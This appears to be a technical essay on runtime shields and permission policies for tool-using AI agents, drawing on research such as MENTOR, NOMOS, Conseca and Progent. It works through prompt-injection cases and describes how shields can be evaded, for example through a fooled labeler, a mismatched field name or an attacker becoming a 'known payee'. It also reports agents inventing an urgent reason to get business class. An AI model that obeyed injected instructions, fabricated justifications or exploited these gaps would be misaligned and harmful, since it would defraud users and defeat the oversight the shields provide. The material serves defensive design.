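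Coverage fails if the agent can delete the backup file with run_command, so that no check on the remove-backup tool ever runs.

The safe-call condition holds automatically if a program has computed W as above, but it can fail if someone lists the acceptable states by hand. A one-step check in effect uses such a list, containing every state except "lost". That list includes "running, no backup", where the job may finish and no call helps.

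### How much the shield interferes

The shield also refuses no more calls than it has to, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. If a call leads outside W, the environment can force an unsafe state using only moves the model permits, whatever the agent does next. No shield working from the same model could therefore allow that call and keep the guarantee.

It is minimum only relative to the model. A clean-up job that touches only scratch tables needs no backup, but the model above doesn't record which tables a job touches, so the shield refuses the launch anyway. A more detailed model would remove this false refusal but make the game larger. Much of the skill in building this kind of shield is deciding which facts to leave out of the model, because each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and twenty such facts can produce about a million.

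A shield based on the same W can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield passes on the chosen action if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. Both give the same guarantee, but they suit different tools.

Offering a list works well for tool names. The harness can leave the launch tool off the list until a backup exists, so the agent never wastes a turn requesting it. A list doesn't work for arguments, because nobody can list every safe email. Correction works for arguments, and also for a finished agent that has no information about the shield. But the replacement may be nothing like the action the agent chose. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version, it is an arbitrary safe action. A language model that tries to launch a job and gets a backup made instead could become badly confused unless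 the harness reports the substitution. A milder correction is to refuse the call and invite another, which amounts to substituting "wait".

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to visit certain squares in a small grid world without hitting walls or a moving opponent. Only the learner that ranked three actions and was not penalised for unsafe ones found the best route, while learners that submitted a single action settled for a worse route.

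The other tests included a simulated car, which was still crashing at the end of training without a shield but never crashed with one. The program computed the car's shields in two seconds, but all the test environments were far simpler than an office computer. The shield is still needed after training. A learner may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield replaces them with safe ones, and even penalising those choices does not guarantee that it will stop.

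### When "do nothing" is a safe fallback

For most tool calls, a shield can check just the next state instead of solving a game. This is enough when waiting in any safe state leads to another safe state, whatever the environment does. The calculation of W then removes nothing on its first pass, so W is the set of all safe states. An ordinary precondition on send_email works because refusing the call leaves the email unsent, and the shield can keep refusing. Checking only the next state wouldn't be enough for a car heading for a cliff, because waiting doesn't keep the car safe.

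Waiting is no longer safe once something is under way that will continue without the agent. Examples include the deletion job, a free trial that becomes a paid subscription on Friday, a firewall port the agent opened for a quick test, and a half-finished database migration. Before relying on refusal, a designer can go through the states the agent's calls can produce and check what would happen in each if the agent took no further action.

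*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can count ticks and block logins. It cannot enforce a deadline, such as the ten-minute limit on the inbox summary, because the violation is completed by a tick, which the monitor cannot prevent.

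The end of the deletion job is another event the shield can observe but not prevent. By Basin and colleagues' test, the shield therefore cannot enforce "the job never finishes without a backup" as it stands. Instead, it enforces a stricter rule about launching the job and removing the backup, both of which it can prevent. Computing W is one way to find the least restrictive such rule.

### What stopping can enforce, and what editing adds

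Monitors that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties and, as Schneider noted, not all of those. They cannot enforce deadlines, for example. Other requirements depend on more than a single run. Whether an email reveals something about the user's inbox depends partly on what the agent would have written if the inbox had been different. A monitor that observes one run can only enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's rule against sending after reading.

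Several of Schneider's monitors can watch the same program and together enforce all their rules, because any of them can stop it. Shields that need a safe call in every state may not combine so easily. For example, an added privacy rule might require the agent to remove every backup within a week. On the seventh day of a long clean-up job, the privacy shield requires the removal and the deletion shield forbids it. Each shield still has a safe call, but no call is safe under both. Computing one winning region for both rules solves this, because the shield then blocks the launch of any job that might run past the deadline.

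Edit automata are a stronger class of monitor. They can suppress an agent's actions and insert actions on its behalf, which lets them enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must have a matching receipt. This is not a safety property, because a run with a payment but no receipt breaks the rule but can be repaired by adding the receipt. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either block the payment or risk the run ending before the receipt is issued. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent issues the receipt, then release both. If the agent never issues the receipt, the payment is never made.

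For tool calls, this works like the held draft and has the same weakness, since the agent may need the payment's result before it can write the receipt. The edit automaton could write the receipt itself, but then somebody would have to program it to do part of the agent's job.

### Uncertain environments

The game treats every possible outcome as if it will happen, which is too strict when a small risk is unavoidable. If any backup might be corrupt, any launch might end in a loss, so W again excludes every state with a running job. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the total probability of a violation below a chosen limit p.

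The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Earlier probabilistic shields needed those probabilities in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples and put an interval around each one. They assume an adversary picks the worst values within the intervals.

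Their shield begins by computing a number β(s) for every state. This is an upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from s and the adversary does its worst. The shield also carries a budget y, the probability of violation that the agent may still spend, which starts at p. The agent proposes an action, or a random choice among actions, together with a budget v(s′) for each possible next state s′, which must be at least β(s′). The shield accepts if

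E₍ₐ₎ [ max over μ of E₍ₛ′∼μ₎ v(s′) ] ≤ y

where μ ranges over the next-state probabilities that the intervals permit for action a. In words, the budget that the agent expects to hand on, in the worst case, must not exceed the budget it has. A violation uses up a budget of 1.

Suppose an organisation accepts a 3% chance of ever losing records, each launch relies on a fresh backup, and 5 of 1,000 test backups failed to restore. A shield that takes the failure rate to be exactly 0.5% allows six launches, which together carry a risk of just under 3%. But the 95% interval for the rate, computed with the standard formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. A robust shield uses the upper end, so it allows two launches and does not let the agent simply go ahead with a third. If the true rate is 1%, the risk is 5.9% for six launches, almost double the limit,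 and 2% for two.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two theorems about their shield, soundness and optimality. Soundness means that any agent that follows the shield stays within the limit p for all probabilities in the intervals. Optimality means that for every safe way of acting, some way of acting under the shield earns as much reward, up to an error that disappears when β is exact. Optimality needs further assumptions, chiefly that the simplified history available to the shield determines the real one. It also depends on random choices. In the example, the leftover budget would let the agent launch a third job with a probability of about 61%, and few database administrators would want that decision left to chance.

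The guarantee for the real system holds only with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in the experiments. On media streaming, a grid world and the game Pacman, the robust shields met their safety limits, while shields built on single best estimates often missed theirs when samples were few. However, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues checked safety on only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three random seeds. The robust shields were also cautious when they had little data, and in one version of Pacman the method had too few samples to build a shield.

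This method is limited for tool calls because it needs samples of every action in every state of the safety model, and because samples cannot show that an event is impossible. For example, an agent may be able to delete a backup even if this never happened in a thousand runs. The method therefore has to assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

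Attackers are a further problem, because probabilities describe disk failures much better than they describe deliberate attacks. The chance that a web page contains a prompt injection is not stable, since an attacker who learns which pages the agent reads can raise it to 100%. The cautious interval for that chance is 0 to 1, so the designer is back to the worst-case game.

### MENTOR: a game-based shield for language models

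*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a game-based shield to language-model agents that work from a written manual. Its main example is a company's business travel rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book a flight under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

Before any task starts, a language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) translates the manual into formulas about the order of events and conditions on the arguments of tool calls. A conventional program then turns the order formulas into a finite game between the agent and its environment. In each position of the game, the program marks a tool as unsafe if calling it would break a rule at once or make a later breach unavoidable. It marks other tools as progressing if calling them would bring an unfinished duty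 closer to completion. At the start of the travel task, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance check is progressing.

If the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR blocks the call, returns the rule and suggests the distance check with the arguments filled in. If it can read the agent's token probabilities, it can also set the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raise the probability of those that make progress. The advice matters because agents often repeat a blocked call. In one task, the user wanted business class without an urgent reason, so the agent should have booked economy. Another shield, which gives no advice, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and five of those 13 runs ended with no flight booked.

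Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded on a task in all five of five attempts. These are the results for two small commercial models on the MANTRA benchmark:

| Type of task | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
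| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Weak models gained the most. The small open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% on banking tasks from another benchmark. Anand and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026 as agents.

These scores fall far short of the theorem's "never". Part of the gap arises because an agent can fail by leaving a task unfinished, for example by not making a required booking, and a shield cannot force it to make one. MENTOR prevents the agent from stopping while a duty is open, but on MANTRA it gives up after 25 calls. The rest concerns the theorem's conditions.

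The rules may be wrong, since a language model wrote them. A second model produces test cases from the manual, and the two revise until they agree or run out of rounds, but Anand and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct translation. The open model Qwen3 completed 64% of the operations tasks in all three attempts when Opus 5 wrote the rules, but only 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote them.

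Planning in the game also covers only the names of tools, while a separate solver checks the arguments of one call at a time. Suppose a manual allows £500 for a trip that must include a flight and a hotel. A £450 flight is within the limit but may leave the agent unable to afford any hotel, the same kind of dead end as in the deletion job, but caused by the arguments.

The most serious weakness is observation. Much of what MENTOR needs to track arrives as free text, so a language model called the labeler turns the user's request and the tools' replies into facts. If the labeler misreads "about 300 km" as 500 km or more, the shield moves to the wrong position in the game, and all its later decisions may be based on that false state even if it computes them correctly.

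Success on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks depended heavily on the choice of labeler. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 succeeded in three out of three attempts on 80% of tasks. With any of five open models that had no special training in labeling, it did so on 2% to 7%. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded in five out of five attempts on 33% of these tasks, so a shield with a poor labeler was much worse than none. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised the shielded success rate to 68%. The choice of labeler hardly mattered on the retail tasks, perhaps because their rules depend less on free text.

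If a labeler is wrong with probability ε each time and a task needs n labels, the theorem still applies to at least a share 1 − nε of tasks. With an error rate of 1% and 20 labels, that is 80%. Even this weaker guarantee assumes that errors are accidental. An attacker who writes an email or a web page can try different wordings until one gets the wrong label, which makes the average error rate a poor measure of the risk. The agent may also be able to influence the label. If it can write a file and later read it back through a tool whose output goes to the labeler, it can write "backup verified" and cause the shield to treat the backup as verified. The guarantee then no longer holds for an arbitrary base policy.

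Good average results can also hide a labeler that applies its labels to the wrong things. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The system may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and nobody will notice because it stops for both. The mistake becomes dangerous when an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, uses the same labels. Similarly, a labeler that does well with one manual could fail with another that permits different actions.

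A designer can reduce the damage by choosing where each fact comes from. MENTOR does this well in the travel task, where agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason to get business class. It takes the reason from the user's request, not the agent's call, and it blocked the booking in the one shielded run where the agent made up a reason. For the deletion job, the shield could restore a sample of the backup and compare it with the database, which is far more reliable than reading the backup tool's message. If only free text is available, the shield can treat an unclear reply as "no backup" and refuse the launch. This adds an unnecessary step for the agent when the backup was fine, and it doesn't protect against a labeler that is confidently wrong.

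## Setting fixed permission lists and seeing where they run out

A fixed permission list avoids the labeler's errors because it does not depend on free text. The designer names the tools an agent may use, and the shield blocks all others. This may be enough for an agent with one job, but an agent with several jobs is harder to cover.

### Writing the list

Suppose the five-tool assistant has only one job, which is to summarise its user's inbox and email her the result. Its list could look like this:

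| Tool | Entry |
|---|---|
| read_inbox | Allowed for the user's own mailbox |
| send_email | Allowed in plain text to the user's own address, with no other recipients |
| list_transactions | Not on the list |
| send_money | Not on the list |
| run_command | Not on the list |

Under this list, no email can get the agent to pay anyone or to forward the user's messages to a stranger.

To write a fixed permission list, the designer first identifies every tool the harness can run, including any that plug-ins have added. She then permits the tools the job requires and denies the rest by default. If she omits a necessary tool, a task fails and someone complains. Mistakes are harder to spot in a list of forbidden tools, because nobody may notice that a dangerous tool is missing until the agent uses it.

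Rules about arguments can also fail silently. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a rule that blocked a message if its "recipient" field held an unknown address. The email tool's field was named "recipients", so the rule never found an address and never blocked anything. In one test on a simulated Slack workspace, all 15 successful attacks went through tools with this kind of mismatch. A rule that blocks a message unless the field holds a known address would have blocked every message, and somebody would have noticed the mistake quickly.

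The designer should also separate tools that only read from tools that change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reading and text search, and runs them without further checks. But reading can still leak data, because an agent fetching a web page sends the page's address to a server and can write private data into that address. The NOMOS rules for Slack therefore restrict page fetches as well as messages.

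The last step is to narrow what each permitted tool can do, for example by limiting it to one folder or a maximum amount. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical-records assistant with two sets of tools. With two general tools for reading from and writing to the records system, the assistant broke a safety rule in 39% of tasks. With eight narrower tools, one for each operation, it did so in 23%, before the team added any checks. It also completed slightly fewer tasks, 59% instead of 64%.

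### Least privilege and capabilities

Fixed permission lists apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks, since an agent without send_money cannot pay an invoice it has misread.

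Permission to use a named tool is still much broader than a capability in the operating-system sense. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access one particular object. (AI researchers also use "capability" in an unrelated sense, for what a model can do.) According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for computers that run several programs at once. The operating system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and listed the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The program referred to an entry by its number in the list.

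A "send_money" entry on the assistant's permission list allows payments to any account. A capability could allow payments to the landlord's account only. The harness would keep the account number and give the agent a label such as "payee 3". R. Vance could still put his own account number in an email, but the agent would have no field to copy it into. The restriction is therefore capability-bound, like the earlier example of a tool without a recipient field. The capability still doesn't establish whether the user wants to pay her landlord today.

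### Why fixed rules suit an agent with one purpose

A person can read a ten-line list before the agent starts and work out what the agent will be able to do. The same call gets the same answer every time, so testers can reproduce a refusal and auditors can compare the log with the list. The check is also quick. NOMOS averaged 3 microseconds per decision and never called a language model. An email that changes what the agent requests can't change what the list permits, as long as the agent has no way to edit the list.

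Fixed rules that check arguments and stored records also have these advantages, as long as the rules are the same for every task. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails and studied how much of an agent's rulebook they can cover. They began with 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, of which 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only five had general rules precise enough to check, and all five tested domain-specific agents. That makes sense, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose assistant should not do.

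The team then took the rules for an airline service agent and an in-car voice assistant from two of those benchmarks, and had language models write a set for the medical-records assistant. Of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour, ordinary code could enforce 93, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, it needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed rules about the order of calls or a way to track where information goes.

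The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and judgement. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with the single word "compensation", but few customers would know to do that.

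Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without the checks:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the violation rate was necessarily zero, because the same checks both blocked and measured violations. The completion rates are more informative. They did not fall, and the gains for the in-car and medical assistants were too large to put down to chance, though the airline gains were not. Completion probably improved because an agent that receives a refusal with an explanation can try something else, whereas an unguarded agent makes the forbidden change and ends the task with the wrong result. Both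 models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules, but GPT-5 still broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant.

The guarded cancel_ticket tool checks who owns a ticket using a user ID, which the agent supplies as an extra argument. A hijacked agent that can look up the ticket's owner could supply the owner's ID and pass the check. The harness should fill in the ID from the customer's login instead.

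### Compiling rules from a written policy

Most organisations keep their rules in prose, so somebody has to turn them into these checks. NOMOS translates a policy document into rules for a shield. It first splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause with the tools it covers and with a condition from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has not confirmed". Programmers have already written the code that tests each condition, so the model only has to choose a condition. NOMOS repeats this five times and keeps the rules that most of the runs produced.

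Before any rule takes effect, a conventional program checks it against the tool definitions. For example, a shop's policy told the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop because of structural defects like this. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off in a separate run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

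A rule can pass the structural checks and still misstate the policy. One telecoms policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that instead prohibited requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Replaying old conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

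Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark used for Agent-C, with a small open model as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| Measure | Airline, no shield | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no shield | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
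| Tasks completed at the first attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The size of the airline improvement depends on whether the policy lets one "yes" from the customer cover several announced changes. Many of the violations were second changes made after a single "yes", and under the looser reading the unguarded rate is 36.8%. The guarded airline agent also made only a third as many changes, although it completed at least as many tasks. In retail, about half of the remaining violations broke two clauses that the compiler had missed. A missed clause produces no error message, so someone still has to compare the compiled rules with the policy document. The company behind NOMOS has published the rules but not the program, so outsiders cannot rerun the translation.

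### Reported attacks and executed attacks

Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while it works on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the team wrote a page of rules for each of its four settings, partly with the attacks in mind. The results would be more impressive if the rules had been written by someone who had never seen the attacks.

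In the banking setting, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without a shield and in none with NOMOS. With NOMOS, the agent still requested the attacker's call in 122 of 288 cases, but the shield blocked the call each time.

In other settings, the benchmark's success rate was misleading. These are the results for Llama 3.3, a second open model, with NOMOS in place:

| Setting | Attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful | Of all attacks, counted as successful and a harmful call ran |
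|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slack | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Workspace | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In all eleven Slack attacks counted as successful, the agent tried to invite the attacker's user to the workspace, add him to a channel and then remove him. NOMOS blocked all three calls every time, but AgentDojo scores this attack by the calls the agent requests, so it counted the refused calls as a success. In the travel tasks, most of the counted attacks were only meant to make the agent recommend a hotel or a place in its answer, which involves no tool call for a shield to refuse.

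AgentDojo's count also missed some harm. In nine workspace cases, the agent deleted emails or files on the attacker's orders, including 37 emails in total, but AgentDojo recorded the attacks as failures because they did not achieve their main goal of sending data out. Judging a shield therefore requires checking which calls ran and what they did.

### When one agent has several jobs

If the assistant must also handle the refund, the designer has to add list_transactions and send_money to its list. But send_money is then also available during the inbox summary, when the assistant may use it to pay Vance. Some harnesses offer a third kind of entry, "ask the user", which leaves the decision to a person.

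More generally, let Nᵢ be the set of tools that task i needs. The smallest list that breaks no task is the union

N = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ

and during task i the agent also holds every tool in N that is not in Nᵢ. Adding another kind of task can only make N larger. Least privilege asks for the smallest set of privileges that "the job" requires, and for a single-purpose agent the job never changes. For a general assistant, the job changes with every request, so a fixed list can meet the principle only if all its tasks need the same tools.

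Sometimes it helps to split the assistant into two agents, one that can read the inbox but has no payment tools and another that can make payments but can't see the inbox. This works until the user says "pay the invoice Priya emailed me", which requires both inbox access and payment tools.

### How lists grow

An entry on a list can also permit far more than it appears to. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so an agent with permission to run python can write a script to delete files, read passwords or contact a server. Unless a sandbox limits what the script can do, allowing python amounts to allowing every command. The command "npm run test" has the same weakness as "make clean", because a project file determines what it does, and an agent that is allowed to edit the project can change that file first.

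Users add such entries because permission prompts interrupt their work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as python or node, which are nearly equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

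The users were probably not being careless each time, since a developer who has approved thirty harmless Python scripts in a morning has a good reason to stop the prompts. But the permission remains after the work is done, and it covers any later script, whatever that script does.

Anthropic responded by suspending the broadest allow-rules in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. Otherwise, commands that matched those rules would skip the classifier. The suspended rules are those that allow any shell command, any script for an interpreter, or the run commands of package managers. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. The user's settings file does not change, and the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

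This seems a sensible compromise, since many users wrote these rules for sessions where they approved other actions by hand. But the harness needs a list of overly broad rules, and Anthropic concedes that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". A rule for an obscure interpreter could still get through.

### What finer rules fix

Rules about arguments can remove part of the dilemma over send_money, as can attribute-based rules, which also use facts about the people and objects involved, such as who owns an account or whether a payee is new. One of the NOMOS banking rules allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. The assistant can therefore keep send_money and refund last week's sender, who is in the history, while the shield refuses to pay Vance during the inbox summary because he is not.

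The rule doesn't stop misdirected payments to people the user knows. In 8 of the 288 banking cases with the first model, the agent followed an attacker's instructions and paid somebody in the transaction history, and the rule allowed it. With Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and cost the simulated users $41,250, including $40,000 paid during a task in which the user had only asked a question. NOMOS has a separate rule that the user must have requested the change, but its test treats every payment to a known payee as requested.

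An attacker could also try to become a known payee. If Vance sends the user a penny, his account appears in her history, and the rule may allow a £400 payment to him. Yu and colleagues point out this weakness. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so the zero in the banking results was measured without this kind of attack. The designer could allow payments only to people the user has paid before, but that would block the refund if she has never paid the sender.

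A rule that checks only an email's recipient can't catch a problem with its contents. In one travel task, the user asked the agent to email a particular address, and an injected instruction caused it to send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there. The rule did not block the email because the recipient was correct.

Stricter rules about recipients can stop an assistant from completing most tasks in some jobs. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, NOMOS mostly allows the agent to use only channels, people and web addresses that the user has named. But a typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, without giving its address. The agent has to find the address by reading, which is also how it finds an attacker's link. The share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3% in Slack and from 87.5% to 65.0% in the office workspace. The losses were smaller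 in banking (79.2% to 70.8%) and travel (75.0% to 70.0%), where users usually name the payee or the hotel, or the payee is already in the records. These smaller losses could be due to chance.

More detail about the call cannot solve the whole problem. A fixed rule is in effect a function

f(tool, arguments, records) → allow or refuse

Suppose Dana sent the user £50 last week. In one case, the user asks the agent to refund Dana, and the agent requests a £50 payment to Dana's account. In another, with the same records, the user asks for an inbox summary, an email claims that Dana needs her money back, and the agent requests the same payment. The function receives the same inputs both times, so it must return the same answer, but it should allow the first payment and block the second. To distinguish the two cases, the shield also needs the user's request as an input.

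Authorisation software can already store permissions for a single task. *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, from the documentation for one such system, OpenFGA, describes an agent that starts each task with no permissions and receives only those the task requires. A permission can cover a whole tool or one target within it, such as a single Slack channel. It can expire after ten minutes or after two calls, and the application deletes it when the task ends. The assistant could receive permission to make one payment of £50 to Dana's account for the refund, and it would receive no payment permission for the inbox summary.

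If a user chooses "always allow this", the application can store the permission for all of the agent's future tasks, and the task permissions gradually turn back into a fixed list. Somebody also has to decide, before a task begins, which permissions it needs. OpenFGA can store and check those permissions, but it cannot work out from "refund the person who sent me money last week" that the person is Dana and the amount is £50. OpenFGA's documentation describes translating a user's intent into the right set of permissions as an active area of research.

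## Deriving permissions from the user's task

A user would soon tire of translating every request into permissions, and a developer can't do it for requests that nobody has made yet. Several research groups therefore have a language model read the request before the agent starts and write a permission policy for that one task. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every tool call.

### What context can include

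Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can tell from an action's content alone whether an agent should take it. One of them went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark for web agents, and found for each an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same action. In AgentDojo, for example, forwarding a Facebook security code to an outsider is theft, but a user might well send a login code to a trusted partner. Some of the situations are far-fetched (one explains $30,000 sent in pieces of under $10,000 as a down payment), but a shield that always refused these 45 actions would certainly refuse some honest requests.

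They propose four questions to ask about every action:

| Question | Their name for it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the command? | Source Authorization | A web page contains an order to delete the user's stored summaries, and the agent obeys it |
| Is the task sanctioned? | Task Alignment | An agent investigating one user's login problem starts changing password rules for the whole organisation |
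| Does the action serve the task? | Action Alignment | An agent told to free up storage space deletes the production database |
| Do data stay separate? | Data Isolation | A legal assistant learns a sealed witness's name on one case and mentions it to a lawyer on another |

The answers can change during a run, because the agent keeps reading new material, so Siu and colleagues want a check at every step.

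Siu and colleagues judge whether an action serves the task by comparing it with the agent's current objective, which may not be the user's. If Vance's email has changed the assistant's objective to paying him, a £400 payment passes this check. The failure shows up only in the answers to the other questions, because Vance had no authority to give the command and the user never approved the task.

A shield can avoid this problem by comparing each call with the user's request and ignoring the agent's current objective. The systems below mostly work this way. They establish who gave the command by deriving permissions from the user's request and as little else as possible. They then check whether the request requires the call. They do much less to keep data separate between tasks, since each permission policy usually covers only one task.

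### Rules written once per task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an earlier, simpler system built by two of the researchers who later developed Sapien. Conseca gives a model the user's request, the tool documentation, some example policies and "trusted context", meaning facts that the developer believes no attacker can write. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may call it, a condition on the arguments, and a reason in plain English. Code then checks each call against the conditions and returns the reason with its decision.

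In one example, Alice asks her agent to "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The generated policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent".

These restrictions are sensible but looser than they look. The agent writes the subject line itself, so the condition on the subject doesn't test whether the original email was urgent. According to the stated reason, the recipient must be on the list of users from work, but the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons and conditions match, and they suggest a simpler language for the conditions.

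They tested a prototype on 20 tasks with files and emails, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now several generations old:

| Permissions | Tasks completed, average of five trials |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |

In the Conseca evaluation, a planted email told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to employee@work.com. An unrestricted agent did this even when the user had only asked it to categorise her emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. The address belonged to the user's own company, so a fixed rule against emailing outsiders would not have stopped the attack. The test covered only one attack on a small set of invented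 tasks, so it illustrates the design but is weak evidence of how well it works.

Conseca's model can write more precise rules when it is allowed to see more context. If it can see the company's address list, for example, it can limit emails to myteam@work.com instead of everyone at work.com. But each added source of context gives attackers another place to hide instructions. The prototype trusts file names, so an attacker who gets an attachment saved to the user's folders could hide an instruction in its name.

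Conseca's rules also apply to one call at a time. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending many emails can be harmful even if each one is harmless.

### Rules that change during the run

Conseca's rules stay the same until the task ends, but an agent often finds out what it needs only after it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model can revise the rules as the agent works. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The initial rules allow only a search for that email.

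Alice's email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also allowing the agent to read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. After the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model limits Slack messages to that name.

One of the recent messages then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. The model that revises the rules also reads this message, so the attacker may be able to talk it into allowing send_email. Progent therefore uses a conventional program to classify every revision. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. A revision from P to P′ is a narrowing if

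A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, Progent uses Z3, the same solver as Agent-C, to search for arguments that P′ would accept and P would refuse. If there are none, Progent applies the revision automatically. If there are any, the revision needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. For example, lowering a payment limit from £100 to £50 is a narrowing. Changing the limit to "£50, or any amount to Dana" is an expansion, because the old rules would have refused £200 to Dana.

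Between approvals, therefore, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It prevents an attacker from adding a permission without approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules were tight enough to begin with. In the Slack example, the approved expansion doesn't yet limit the recipient, so a hijacked agent could message other people until the next revision. An attacker could also get the model to remove a permission that the task needs, and Progent would apply the change without asking anyone. This would make the task fail but wouldn't allow an unauthorised call.

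These are the results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No shield | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, no revisions | 2.5% |
| Revisions allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

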